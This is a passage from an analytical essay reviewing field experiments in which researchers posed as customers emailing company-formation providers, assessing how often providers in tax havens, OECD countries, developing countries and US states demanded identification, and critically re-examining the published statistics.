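The published figures for this check vary. *Funding Terror* reports that 83 percent of the silent international firms and 94 percent of the silent American ones still did not answer. Allred and colleagues report that fewer than 5 percent of silent firms answered. Even if 83 percent is right, only about one in six silent international firms was willing to answer a harmless stranger.

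The check has two weaknesses. A firm that had already dismissed two odd emails as fraud might well delete a third from another unknown foreigner. The check also left out firms that answered one customer and ignored another, even though these firms were the most likely to have ignored a customer deliberately.

Random assignment provides better evidence of whether silence meant refusal. In the international sample, the share of firms that did not reply rose from 45 percent with the placebo email to 58 percent with the terrorism version. Since the groups were otherwise alike, about 13 firms in every 100 must have stayed silent because of who was asking. Some silence was therefore refusal, at least when the customer looked dangerous. The follow-up suggests that the 45 percent of firms that ignored a polite Norwegian or New Zealander were mostly indifferent.

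Whether unanswered emails are counted matters most for the United States. Non-compliant offers came in response to 8.4 percent of all emails in the international sample and 9.2 percent in the US sample, but as a share of replies they were two and a half times as common in the US sample. The share of all emails is better for estimating how many emails a criminal would have to send, while the share of replies is better for judging how providers treat the customers they are willing to deal with.

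Law firms accounted for much of the non-response in the United States. Only 16.6 percent of emails to US law firms got a reply, compared with 55.5 percent for firms that specialise in forming companies. The overall reply rate implies that about five in six US emails went to law firms. Many of these firms may have been on the list only because the researchers had searched for "business law", and may never have sold companies to strangers by email. The US average is therefore a poor measure of how specialist firms respond, and these are the firms that a customer looking for a shell company would be most likely to contact.

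### Offers, scams and search results

The researchers stopped once they knew which documents a provider wanted, so they did not learn whether a provider that offered a company by email would still demand a passport before completing the order. BYU News, from the university where Nielson worked, confirms that the experiments involved only emails and no transactions.

Allred and colleagues are confident that the offers were genuine. Providers told them in interviews that sending a client mixed messages about paperwork is bad business, since a firm that wants documents wants them early so that it can finish the sale. They also say that Sharman, in his first test, followed 45 firms to the final step and none changed its mind. That overstates his test. He bought only three companies, and the Wyoming provider eventually asked for a scan, though perhaps only for the bank account. The interviews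 are better evidence. Still, the experiment measured how many firms were willing to make an offer, and some customers would probably have faced further questions if they had gone ahead.

The emails may have pushed the results the other way. In nearly every version, the customer asked which identity documents he would need, which may have reminded some providers to ask for them. For comparison, the researchers included a version that did not mention documents, but the main table in the 2012 report omits it.

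Some providers suspected a scam. One told a customer with a Scandinavian first name that he would "die poor and sad" and added, "I will be leaving you nothing in my will." An American provider mocked another customer for using a free email account. If many careful firms deleted the emails as suspected fraud, the firms that replied would be less careful than average, and the share of lax replies would overstate how common lax firms are.

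The researchers had tried to prevent this by modelling the customers on real ones, and more than half of the international emails did get an answer. If all the emails looked equally suspicious, including the placebo, this would affect the overall rates more than the comparisons between versions. But the terrorism and corruption emails may have looked more like scams than the placebo did. In that case, some providers who seemed to be avoiding a customer linked to terrorism or corruption were only avoiding a suspected scam. The difference may matter little to the provider, but only avoidance of the terrorism or corruption risk is evidence that the risk-based approach works.

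The sample may also be unrepresentative, because the researchers found most of the firms online and wrote to them only in English. Allred and colleagues defend both choices. People in the trade told them that providers do most of their business by email, and a customer from Finland or Austria would naturally write to a foreign firm in English. They also argue that firms with a visible website are likely to be stricter than those that hide, which would make their estimates of laxity too low. That argument is plausible but unproven, as it was for Sharman's first test.

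Writing the emails in English may have reduced replies more in some countries than in others. In the 2017 article's data, about a third of emails to tax havens got no answer, compared with 47 percent in OECD countries and 56 percent in developing countries. Providers in tax havens depend on foreign customers, so they are used to answering emails in English, while a lawyer in a country with few such customers may not bother. The experiment is therefore most informative about firms that sell companies to foreigners, which are also the firms that matter most for cross-border crime. It is less informative about how firms would treat a local customer who approached them in the local language, by telephone or in person.

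### Deceiving the firms

The researchers lied to thousands of people who had not agreed to take part in a study. A university ethics committee approved the plan. The researchers argued that such deception is acceptable if it burdens the subjects little, causes them no pain, is likely to bring large benefits and is the only way to answer the question. They also stayed within the law. Signing company papers in a false name would have been a crime, so once a provider had listed the documents it required, they replied as the customer, thanking it and saying that his needs had been met.

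They argue convincingly that the experiment needed deception, since lax firms would probably not have admitted in a survey that they were lax. Sharman had deceived firms less by using his own name, but this experiment required posing as eight Scandinavians and Australians and as a consultant from Turkmenistan.

The experiment took little of each firm's time. The 2012 report estimates that a reply took three to five minutes, and Allred and colleagues put it at five to ten. The roughly 2,900 replies therefore took between about 150 and 500 hours in total. The researchers weighed this time against the harm done by crimes that depend on shell companies, and the fact that no government had measured how well its rules worked.

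This calculation leaves out some harms. A few providers threatened to report the emails to the police, who might have spent time looking for a customer who did not exist. Honest consultants from Yemen or Uzbekistan may have found it harder to get an answer from a firm that had just received a suspicious email from an invented compatriot. The customer in the IRS version also misled firms in the US sample by telling them that the tax authority enforced disclosure rules, although *Funding Terror* acknowledges that the agency does not enforce identification requirements for companies.

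The researchers also destroyed all information that could identify a firm or its staff, so that nobody could be punished for their replies. This kept the risk to the subjects low, which was one of the conditions for deceiving them. But it also meant that no regulator could find out which firms had offered an anonymous company to a man who seemed to be a financier of terrorism.

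## Where did providers ask for proof of identity, and where did they not?

Providers in tax havens asked for certified proof of identity far more often than providers elsewhere, and American providers almost never asked for it. Worldwide, 48 percent of replies did not meet the full standard, and in 22 percent the provider asked for no identification.

Those averages depend heavily on how many American firms were on the list. In a later tally, Findley and colleagues count 2,781 replies, including 616 in which the provider asked for no identification. The US sample accounted for 24 percent of all replies but 44 percent of those 616. Without it, the share with no identification request would have been about 16 percent instead of 22 percent, so the overall figure reflects the makeup of the researchers' list more than practice in a typical country.

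In *Overall compliance, tax havens, OECD and developing countries*, a chapter of their book, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) remark that the overall result might have been even worse. FATF reports had long indicated that both members and non-members had trouble meeting the standard. The differences between groups of countries surprised them more than the overall result did.

### Tax havens, rich countries and poor countries

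Getting an offer of an anonymous company took more than three times as many approaches in tax havens as in OECD countries, although governments and campaigners had mostly assumed that tax havens were the problem. The Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of approaches needed to get one offer without identification, was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in OECD countries. This means that about 4, 8 and 13 percent of all emails, respectively, led to such an offer.

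Later publications report slightly different counts. *Funding Terror* gives 24.4 for tax havens, and Findley and colleagues' 2022 paper gives "around 10" for the OECD. The OECD count of 7.8 comes from the international sample, which had only 63 American firms. Adding the US sample would raise it to about 10, which probably explains the difference.

The next table shows what providers did when they replied. The first three columns, calculated from Allred and colleagues' data, cover the placebo emails and three versions that mentioned the rules. The last column covers all the emails to the US sample, including those from riskier customers, but the placebo emails alone give almost the same percentages.

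| Reply | Tax havens | Developing countries | OECD countries | US sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for certified identification | 55% | 22% | 25% | 2% |
| Asked for uncertified identification | 28% | 38% | 27% | 8% |
| Asked for none | 7% | 18% | 25% | 42% |
| Refused | 10% | 23% | 24% | 49% |
| Number of replies | 392 | 441 | 310 | 660 |

The tax havens' lead is far too large to be due to chance. It is less clear that developing countries did better than OECD countries. Providers in developing countries were less likely to skip asking for proof of identity, but more likely to accept an uncertified copy. If every reply short of the full standard counts as a failure, the failure rate was 55.6 percent in developing countries, 51.2 percent in OECD countries and 35.5 percent in tax havens. The difference between developing and OECD countries is small enough to be due to chance. Findley,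 Nielson and Sharman, in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, claim only that firms in poor nations "sometimes" comply more.

In the 2012 report, Findley and colleagues conclude more boldly that if poor countries can outperform rich ones, enforcing the rule can't cost much, so rich countries must be unwilling rather than unable to enforce it. They may be right about rich countries, but the comparison with poor ones supports them only on whether providers ask for any document at all. Certified identification was about equally rare in both groups. The small island tax havens are better evidence, because their providers did much better under far smaller governments.

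The tax havens' advantage also shrinks if unanswered emails are counted, because providers there answered more of them. Providers offered a company without certified identification, sometimes asking for an uncertified copy, in response to 23.6 percent of emails to tax havens, 24.7 percent to developing countries and 27.4 percent to OECD countries. Although tax havens were much harder for a customer who would show no identification, one willing to send an uncertified scan would have needed about four emails to get an offer in any of the three groups.

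### The United States

US providers look much laxer than those in the international sample only if unanswered emails are excluded. Lax offers made up about the same share of all emails in both samples, and the US share was below the 13 percent for OECD countries. But most American firms never answered, so lax offers made up 41.5 percent of US replies, compared with 16.5 percent of replies in the international sample.

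The 2012 report concludes that anonymous companies were easier to get in the United States than in the rest of the world. It bases this on the shares of all emails, 9.2 and 8.4 percent, which are too close to support the claim. The shares of replies do support it, but only for a customer who has already found a firm that replies.

American providers rarely asked for documents of any kind. In their 660 replies, they refused the customer 324 times, offered a company without identification 274 times, asked for an uncertified copy of identification 52 times, and asked for a certified copy 10 times. One provider told the customer it needed only a name for the new company.

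Findley and colleagues divide the 10 compliant replies by the 1,722 firms in the sample and print the result as 0.00058, but the correct figure is 0.0058, or 0.58 percent. *Funding Terror* counts nine compliant firms and gives 0.523 percent. Both percentages include the many firms that never answered. Even among the replies, only 1.5 percent included a request for certified identification.

American firms refused many customers, but few of these refusals seem to have had to do with risk. In their 2022 paper, Findley and colleagues note that refusal rates varied little between high-risk and low-risk customers, so the refusals do not show that firms were good at spotting suspicious customers. Firms gave various reasons for turning business down. A lawyer who serves only local businesses would refuse a Norwegian consultant whatever the rules on identification.

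American law firms were much less likely than specialist incorporation firms to offer an anonymous company, mostly because they refused service. They seldom answered emails, whereas law firms in the international sample replied to 41.8 percent, according to *Funding Terror*. In the 2012 report's ranking by Dodgy Shopping Count, American law firms come in the top third, between Turkey and Hong Kong, and the specialists come second from last, ahead of only Kenya.

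*Funding Terror* overstates its findings when it says that an anonymous company was easier to form in the United States than in any other country. In the article's own ranking, this was true of the specialists, but American providers as a whole were only in the bottom third.

American law explains much of this. No state required anyone to report a company's beneficial owner, according to a Treasury study that *Funding Terror* cites. In 14 states, a limited liability company, a common type of American company, did not even have to report its members or managers. States regulated company formation, and a 1997 Supreme Court ruling bars Congress from forcing them to carry out federal programmes. A firm that asked a customer for a notarised passport would therefore have done unpaid work that its competitors could skip.

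The states had little reason to change this by themselves, because they compete for company registrations and a state that demanded more paperwork could lose business to another state. Tax Justice Network's *How the United States became a secrecy jurisdiction* (2015) attributes the tolerance of anonymous companies in states such as Delaware and Nevada to this race to the bottom. Findley and colleagues' book describes one result of the competition, a small house in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that was the formal address of 2,000 companies.

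### How far to trust the rankings

*Funding Terror* ranks 38 states by the share of replies in the experiment that either demanded certified identification or refused service. Delaware had the lowest share, Nevada the fourth lowest and Wyoming the fifth lowest. Montana and Alabama ranked between Delaware and Nevada, although neither is known for selling companies to foreigners.

Montana and Alabama may rank where they do by chance. The 660 American replies average about 13 per state, and the chart includes states with as few as five. In a state with five replies, a single reply moves the score by 20 percentage points. The case against Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming is stronger because the Treasury's financial crime unit had also criticised them as attractive places to form shell companies. The unit had criticised Oregon too, but Oregon ranked in the better half of the chart.

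A good score for a state is just as uncertain. The 2012 report found no lax offers in eleven states, and *Funding Terror* suggests studying the regulations of four of them (Arkansas, Maine, Minnesota and Utah). But if providers in a state were exactly as lax as the national average, there would still be about a 7 percent chance of finding no lax offers in five replies, and a 20 percent chance in three. A state where no firm replied would automatically get a perfect score. It would make sense to look for an explanation in the regulations only after more emails had confirmed that providers in these states were stricter than average.

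Arkansas's ranking also depends on the measure used. The state had no lax offers, but it ranks near the middle of the 38 states when only certified identification and refusals count as success. Its providers must have asked for uncertified documents fairly often.

The country rankings have the same weaknesses, even though they include only countries with at least 25 approaches. Eight countries had no lax offers: the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Denmark, Israel, Jersey, Jordan, the Seychelles and the United Arab Emirates. An average country approached 25 times would have no lax offers about one time in nine, so with about 60 countries in the ranking, one or more of the eight may have had none by chance.

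The Cayman Islands and Jersey belong most clearly on that list, because they are also the top two in *Funding Terror*'s ranking. The Bahamas falls to the middle of that ranking. Dominica falls much further, from the better half by Dodgy Shopping Count to fifth from the bottom when an uncertified copy is not counted in its favour.

Britain, by contrast, is near the bottom by Dodgy Shopping Count but near the middle of *Funding Terror*'s chart, so it seems that some British providers were strict and others asked for nothing. The article's text nevertheless puts Britain near the bottom of that chart, along with Germany, which is not on the chart.

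Tax havens also differed from one another, with Panama and Barbados both in the lower half of the ranking by Dodgy Shopping Count. The result for tax havens as a group is much more reliable than the result for any one of them because it is based on hundreds of replies instead of a dozen or two.

### Did laws and official ratings predict what firms did?

The FATF sent out questionnaires, made inspections and discussed the results with other governments, then rated each country on each Recommendation as non-compliant, partially compliant, largely compliant or compliant. Allred and colleagues tested whether these ratings matched providers' behaviour.

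| What the Recommendation covers | Countries rated | Rated non-compliant | Rated fully compliant | Variation in firms' behaviour explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by banks | 156 | 46.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Identity checks by other trades, including providers | 162 | 70.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Governments' access to owners' names | 160 | 30.6% | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The last column shows how much of the difference between countries' compliance rates each rating explains, with 100 percent meaning that the rating predicts compliance perfectly. Each figure comes from a regression, a statistical method for estimating how closely one measure follows another, using a little over 100 countries. Only the rating for governments' access to owners' names had a statistically significant link with compliance. Countries rated one step higher on it had compliance rates about six percentage points higher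 on average, but the rating explained just under 4 percent of the differences between countries.

The middle row is the most damaging result for the FATF, because that Recommendation tells providers to identify customers. The rating may have failed to predict their behaviour for innocent reasons. It also covered casinos, estate agents and lawyers, so a country could fail because of its casinos. And 70 percent of countries got the same bottom grade, so the grade reveals little about how they differ.

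The rating for banks was even less likely to predict what providers would do, since banks are a different business. The researchers' figures were also uncertain, because in a country with ten replies, luck alone could easily move the measured compliance rate by 15 points. Such errors would weaken any link with the ratings. The test therefore shows that nobody could have used the ratings to find out where providers asked for passports, but it does not show that the inspections were worthless.

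A second comparison used laws instead of ratings. A separate research team had built an index, Regulation of Illicit Financial Flows (RIFF), which tracks the laws of 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. It covers matters such as bank secrecy, bearer shares, customer checks and the registration of beneficial owners. The researchers combined these into one score using factor analysis, which finds the main pattern that a set of measures has in common. RIFF deliberately records only the content of laws, not whether anyone enforces them.

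The two teams worked together on the 2022 paper by Findley and colleagues, which compared the index's 2010 scores with how often providers complied in the experiment, leaving out places with fewer than ten replies. They call the relationship "relatively strong". It is stronger than the link with any of the FATF ratings, but the index accounted for only 17 percent of the differences in compliance (*r*² = 0.17).

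Part of the gap probably exists because RIFF covers more than the rules for providers. A country can improve its score by criminalising terrorist financing or agreeing to share tax information, neither of which requires providers to ask for proof of identity. An index limited to the rules for providers might have predicted their behaviour better.

American providers complied far less than their country's score would suggest, making the United States the main outlier among the countries that matter most in this trade. The large gap is not surprising, because the score included credit for laws on banks and money laundering, while providers had no duty to identify customers. British providers also did somewhat worse than Britain's laws suggested.

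The researchers take the result as a sign that changes in the law had changed firms' behaviour. The result fits that view but doesn't prove it, because they compared different countries at one time, not the same countries before and after a reform. Strict laws may also have been easier to pass in places where firms were already careful.

### Why did tax havens do better?

Findley and colleagues' main explanation is international pressure. Tax havens made up most of the FATF's first blacklist in 2000, and they had a lot to lose from being on it. Allred and colleagues point out that these places have little international power and depend heavily on selling companies. If foreign banks became wary of Cayman companies, the Cayman Islands could lose an important industry, while a similar setback to Wyoming's industry would barely affect the United States.

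The timing fits this explanation. According to RIFF, nearly every country had weak laws in 1990. By 2000, most rich countries had moved ahead of most offshore centres. By 2010 the order had largely reversed, after rich countries and international organisations had spent a decade pressing offshore centres to reform. The United States faced no comparable pressure. The FATF criticised its rules in 2006, but the blacklist was empty a year later.

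Competition alone cannot explain the difference, because Delaware and the Cayman Islands both compete for foreign customers, yet Cayman providers asked for proof of identity far more often. Tax havens risked being blacklisted again if they competed by asking fewer questions, so a reputation for following the rules became more valuable to them, while Delaware could keep competing by making companies easy to form.

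Blacklisting was not enough everywhere, however. The FATF also blacklisted Israel and the Philippines, neither of which is a typical tax haven. Israeli providers made no lax offers in the experiment, while the Philippines ranked near the bottom. There were few replies from each country, but they hint that pressure on a government works only if the government then changes what firms do.

Licensing, which lets a government inspect and punish providers, is the most likely way for that to happen. *Funding Terror* reports that regulators in tax havens worked very closely with firms to enforce identity checks, and concludes that this is very likely why tax havens did so well. Its evidence comes from interviews at conferences in the tax havens with providers and regulators, who knew the trade well but had good reason to praise their own supervision.

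Providers in Jersey, the Isle of Man, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands asked for proof of identity more often in the experiment than British providers did. All four places have close legal and political ties to Britain, so a difference in legal tradition is unlikely to explain the gap. Outside pressure and close supervision are more plausible explanations, though these places also differ from Britain in size and in how much they rely on selling companies.

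Another possible explanation is that firms in tax havens knew the rules better. Most firms in the researchers' later survey did not know the international standard, but awareness was higher in tax havens. (The introduction to the 2014 book states that firms broke the rules "even while fully aware" of them, which is hard to reconcile with the survey.) Knowledge probably mattered less than supervision, since telling firms about the standard in an email did not make them more likely to ask for certified identification. Firms may have learned the rules because an inspector checked whether they followed them.

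Providers' usual customers may also matter. A provider in the Seychelles, used to foreign clients, probably has a standard list of required documents ready, while one in Ohio may treat a stranger in Norway like a local shopkeeper opening a business. This would explain why providers in tax havens answered more emails and refused fewer customers, but not why specialists in Delaware and Wyoming, who also sell to foreigners, asked for so little proof of identity.

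The experiment could not separate these explanations, but they plausibly worked together, with pressure leading governments to act and supervision then leading firms to comply. The United States lacked both the pressure and the supervision.

### What strict providers do not prove

Identity checks help the police find a criminal later, but they don't stop the criminal from buying a company under a real name. In April 2016, journalists published stories based on the Panama Papers, about 11.5 million leaked documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that formed companies. Vittori's *How Anonymous Shell Companies Finance Insurgents, Criminals, and Dictators* lists drug kingpins and friends of Vladimir Putin among the people the leak exposed. The firm's files contained enough information to identify these clients.

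The experiment measured whether providers asked for identity documents, not whether foreign investigators could later see them. Allred and colleagues use "tax haven" to mean a place that has little transparency and does not exchange tax information with other governments. If a provider in such a place keeps a certified copy of the owner's passport, the owner is traceable in principle but may remain anonymous to a tax inspector in another country.

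The results also don't measure how much dirty money passes through a place. Allred and colleagues mention more than 800,000 companies in the British Virgin Islands. Nobody knows what share of them are untraceable, but if it were one in twenty, for example, that would be 40,000 companies, more than a small country with much laxer providers might have in total.

The Tax Justice Network's Financial Secrecy Index combines a country's secrecy score with its share of the world market for offshore financial services. In 2015 the United States ranked third, with a moderate secrecy score but a fifth of the market. The United States does badly in both the index and the experiment, but its index ranking partly reflects the size of its financial industry, while the experiment recorded whether its providers asked for proof of identity.

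Lax providers are not proof of crime either. In *A Tale of Two Studies*, a reply to *Funding Terror*, a frequent collaborator of Sharman's praises the quality of the experiment but disputes the article's interpretation. *Funding Terror* treats easy access to shell companies as a danger because terrorists use them, but the reply argues that nobody knows whether they do. If they don't, making American providers stricter would do little against terrorism and might divert money from measures that work. The objection is fair, because the experiment shows only where a terrorist could have bought an anonymous company.

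## Did providers react to risky customers, rules, penalties or extra money?

Providers replied less often to customers who looked as if they might finance terrorism than to low-risk customers, and made them fewer offers of anonymous companies. Customers who looked corrupt also got fewer replies than low-risk customers, but about as many such offers. The number of these offers did not detectably change when customers mentioned the FATF's rules, warned of penalties or offered extra money. American firms made fewer of them to customers who mentioned the tax authority.

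The counts below come from the 2012 report by Findley and colleagues. A lax offer is an offer of a company without any identification.

| Sample | Email version | Emails | Lax offers | Lax offers per 100 emails | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | Placebo | 1,118 | 97 | 8.7 | 44.9% |
| International | Corruption | 429 | 38 | 8.9 | 53.6% |
| International | Terrorism | 425 | 23 | 5.4 | 58.1% |
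| International | FATF | 391 | 35 | 9.0 | 48.6% |
| International | Penalties | 383 | 29 | 7.6 | 49.6% |
| International | Premium | 381 | 23 | 6.0 | 49.9% |
| US | Placebo | 829 | 92 | 11.1 | 72.6% |
| US | Corruption | 533 | 54 | 10.1 | 78.2% |
| US | Terrorism | 557 | 32 | 5.7 | 82.2% |
| US | FATF | 549 | 54 | 9.8 | 76.0% |
| US | IRS | 553 | 42 | 7.6 | 79.9% |

### A customer who might finance terrorism

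In the international sample, 5.4 percent of terrorism emails led to a lax offer, compared with 8.7 percent of placebo emails, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. To judge whether luck could explain the gap, suppose that both emails were in fact equally likely to draw a lax offer. The best estimate of their common rate would then be 120 offers in 1,543 emails, or 7.8 percent. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would create between groups this large, would be

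√(0.078 × 0.922 × (1/425 + 1/1,118)) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. The actual gap is 2.1 times as large. Luck would produce a gap of that size, in one direction or the other, about three times in 100, so the result only just passes the usual 5 percent test. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about half a point to six points. *Funding Terror* marks the result as significant at the stricter 1 percent level, which this simple test does not reproduce.

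The evidence is firmer in the US sample, where lax offers fell by almost half, from 11.1 to 5.7 percent of emails. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 tries. These calculations are approximate because they treat every email as independent, although many firms received two. But lax offers fell in two separate sets of firms, which makes the reaction to the terrorism email the best-supported effect on lax offers in the experiment.

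However, the reaction inconvenienced the customer only a little. The Dodgy Shopping Count rose from 11.5 to 18.5 in the international sample and from 9 to 17.4 in the US sample, so he had to send seven or eight more emails than the placebo customer. One provider offered to form his company anonymously for an extra $25.

The researchers describe the result as mixed, because firms also became less likely to ask this customer for an uncertified copy of his identification. *Funding Terror* labels the fall in lax offers "good" and the fall in these requests "bad". The second label is a mistake. The requests fell because more firms stopped answering. Firms had not, on balance, switched to asking for nothing, since offers without identification fell too.

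The next table shows how each outcome in the international sample differed from the placebo, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Terrorism | Corruption | FATF | Penalties | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | +13.2 | +8.7 | +3.7 | +4.7 | +5.0 |
| Refused | −1.0 | −2.7 | −1.9 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| Asked for certified identification | −3.6 | −3.7 | −2.0 | −2.9 | −4.7 |
| Asked for uncertified identification | −5.4 | −2.5 | −0.1 | +2.9 | +1.1 |
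| Asked for none | −3.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −2.6 |

The sum of the last two rows is a better measure of how well providers screened the terrorism customer. Providers made offers without requiring certified identification in reply to 25.1 percent of the placebo emails and 16.5 percent of the terrorism emails. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. A terrorist financier willing to send a false scan would therefore also have found it harder to get a company.

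On this measure, the risk-based approach worked better against terrorism than the researchers concluded, provided that firms were reacting to the risk and not to an Arabic name or a suspected scam. But it did not work as the FATF intended, because firms ignored the risky customer more often rather than asking him for proof or refusing him more often.

### A customer who might be corrupt

In one version of the corruption email, the customer wanted confidentiality "in case of any complications down the road". Across all versions, the corruption email drew lax offers at almost the same rate as the placebo, 8.9 percent compared with 8.7 percent. In the US sample, the rate was lower than for the placebo, 10.1 percent compared with 11.1 percent, but chance could easily explain the difference.

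Findley and colleagues call providers "remarkably insensitive" to corruption risks, but the lack of a detectable difference in lax offers is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In the international sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so the true effect could be a fall or rise of about a third. The researchers sent 429 corruption emails, but they would have needed about 2,300 emails in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of a quarter, from 8.7 to 6.5 percent.

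Providers also reacted to the type of customer. The share of international emails that got no answer rose by almost nine percentage points, an increase that would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 tries. The share also rose by about five points in the US sample, though that result is borderline.

In the international sample, the corruption customer got fewer refusals, fewer requests for certified identification and fewer requests for an uncertified copy, but no fewer anonymous offers. On balance, the firms that stopped answering were ones that would have asked for documents or turned him down anyway. This should worry regulators, because those firms' caution would not have kept a corrupt official from getting an anonymous company.

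The researchers emphasise that the corruption email lowered compliance. In the international sample, the share of emails that led to a request for certified identification fell from 18.9 to 15.2 percent. This fall is statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level. The share of emails that got no reply also rose by more than twice as much, so the fall does not show that any firm relaxed its demands.

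### Why counting only the replies misleads

Firms asked for certified identification in 65 of 199 replies to the corruption email (33 percent) and 211 of 616 replies to the placebo email (34 percent). These counts hardly support the summary of the 2012 report, which also states that even the firms that replied were less likely to demand certified identification from the corruption customer.

Even a large difference among replies would have been hard to interpret, because the type of email also affected how many providers replied. For every 1,000 placebo emails, providers sent about 551 replies, including 87 lax offers. For every 1,000 corruption emails, they sent about 464 replies, including 89 lax offers. The number of lax offers barely changed, but their share of replies rose from 16 to 19 percent because fewer of the other providers replied. Looking only at replies would therefore make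 providers seem laxer towards a corrupt customer.

Random assignment made the firms that received the two emails comparable, but it did not ensure that the firms that answered were comparable. Nobody knows which of the firms that answered the placebo would also have answered the corruption email. Lax firms may have treated both customers the same while some careful firms ignored the riskier email. Or some lax firms may have avoided the riskier customer while an equal number of strict firms became lax. Either explanation would fit the same totals.

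Counting only replies can also hide a real effect. In the international sample, lax offers made up 16 percent of replies to the placebo email and 13 percent of replies to the terrorism email, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Providers reacted to the terrorism email mainly by not answering, so an analyst who left out unanswered emails might conclude that they did not react at all.

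### Rules, penalties and the tax authority

Telling providers about the FATF's rule made no detectable difference to how often they made lax offers. The rate was 9.0 percent in the international sample and 9.8 percent in the US sample, each close to the placebo's. When the customer also mentioned legal penalties, the international rate was 7.6 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for the placebo, a difference that could also be due to chance. As with corruption, each comparison could have missed a change of about three percentage points.

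American firms seemed to react to the mention of the IRS. They made lax offers in reply to 7.6 percent of emails that mentioned it, compared with 11.1 percent of placebo emails, a gap that chance alone would produce about three times in 100. The 2012 report suggests that the IRS gets providers' attention better than the FATF does. That is plausible, since American firms deal with the IRS every year and may never have heard of the FATF. The empty threat may have sounded real because the IRS website listed the agency as a partner of the FATF.

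However, the IRS email also mentioned the FATF's rule, so comparing it with the email that mentioned the FATF alone better isolates the effect of naming the IRS. Those two rates were 7.6 and 9.8 percent, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. So the evidence that American firms fear the IRS more than the FATF is only suggestive.

The publications also disagree about the effect of the IRS email. *Funding Terror* and Zimmerman report that it increased compliance, while the 2015 article by Findley and colleagues reports that it lowered compliance. Firms asked for certified identification in response to 0.4 percent of emails in both groups (three of 829 placebo emails and two of 553 IRS emails). *Funding Terror* and Zimmerman seem to have treated the fall in lax offers as a gain in compliance. The 2015 article probably counted refusals as compliance,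 and these fell from 12.8 to 9.8 percent. Lax offers and refusals both fell because more firms did not reply.

### An offer to pay more

The researchers did not know how providers would respond to an offer to pay extra for confidentiality. Providers might skip the paperwork to get the money, or they might recognise the offer as a warning sign.

When the shoppers offered to pay a premium, requests for certified identification fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent of emails, which is significant at the 5 percent level. Lax offers also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 percent, so the money did not buy more anonymous companies. The 2012 report concludes that a significant proportion of providers "can be bribed to flout international rules". In their summary for the journal that published the 2015 article, Findley and colleagues say more cautiously that offers to pay a premium reduced compliance. This second statement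 is true in the narrow sense that these requests fell, but a reader would naturally take either statement to mean that money bought more anonymous companies.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 0.3, so that fall could be due to chance, but a sizeable rise doesn't fit the data well. Firms also didn't switch in large numbers from requesting certified copies to requesting uncertified ones. Requests for uncertified copies rose by only one point, while non-replies rose by five. The offer most likely put off some strict firms and some lax ones.

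The extra money may still have tempted a few strict firms, even if total acceptances fell because the odd offer scared away more lax ones. One American provider told the terrorism customer that his business could be a front for funding terrorism, then said it would not consider the work for less than $5,000 a month and invited a serious proposal. The researchers used this reply as an example of a refusal that might become an acceptance for enough money. The premium email did not test that possibility well, because it promised extra payment without the haggling that might have followed.

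### Tax havens and the threat of penalties

Allred and colleagues looked at how firms in different groups of countries reacted to the FATF, penalties and norms emails. They report that firms in tax havens were "sensitive" to emails invoking international law, while firms in OECD countries were not. However, none of the three emails significantly increased tax-haven firms' requests for certified identification, and those requests fell steeply after the penalties email, so the reported sensitivity does not mean that these firms became stricter.

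| Outcome in tax havens | Placebo | FATF | Penalties | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 34.8% | 25.7% | 45.3% | 22.9% |
| Refused | 5.7% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identification | 39.8% | 40.6% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Asked for uncertified identification | 15.7% | 24.8% | 22.6% | 18.1% |
| Asked for none | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| Number of emails | 299 | 101 | 106 | 83 |

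The fall from 39.8 to 23.6 percent after the penalties email is one of the few results that stayed significant under the researchers' strictest correction for multiple tests. They infer that firms that would otherwise have asked for a certified passport ignored the customer instead. This probably explains much of the fall, because the no-reply rate rose by 10.5 percentage points.

Requests for uncertified copies rose by 6.9 points when the customer mentioned penalties, so some firms may have lowered their demands. However, the rise is not statistically significant even at the 10 percent level, and the experiment cannot show whether individual firms changed what they asked for. Lax offers stayed at about 4 percent. Mentioning penalties therefore did not help a customer who refused to identify himself, but it may have slightly helped one willing to send a false scan.

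The norms email had a clearer effect in the expected direction. In it, the customer wrote that reputable businessmen want to do the right thing, then asked to avoid disclosing his identity. Refusals in tax havens rose from 5.7 to 14.5 percent, and this result also survived the strictest correction. Allred and colleagues suggest that firms noticed the hypocrisy. If so, they were reacting more to an insincere customer than to an appeal to their principles. Lax offers also rose, from 4.0 to 8.4 percent, but the higher figure reflects only seven offers in 83 emails, so the rise could be due to chance.

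Mentioning the FATF raised the non-response rate from 51.1 to 64.6 percent in developing countries but lowered it by nine percentage points in tax havens. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it helps explain why the email seemed to have so little effect overall, since the average combined opposite reactions. One possible reason is that firms in tax havens were more likely to know the FATF's standard, so a customer who cited it may have sounded informed to them, while a lawyer in a poor country may have seen a long and puzzling email from a stranger.

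### Three theories of why firms comply

The researchers designed the emails about rules to test three international relations theories. The managerial theory, associated with legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, is that most governments want to obey international rules and break them mainly because the rules are unclear or governments lack information or resources. Rationalists expect people to obey when breaking a rule would harm them more than it benefits them. Constructivists expect people to obey because they share an idea of proper conduct and would feel ashamed, or lose standing with their peers, if they did not.

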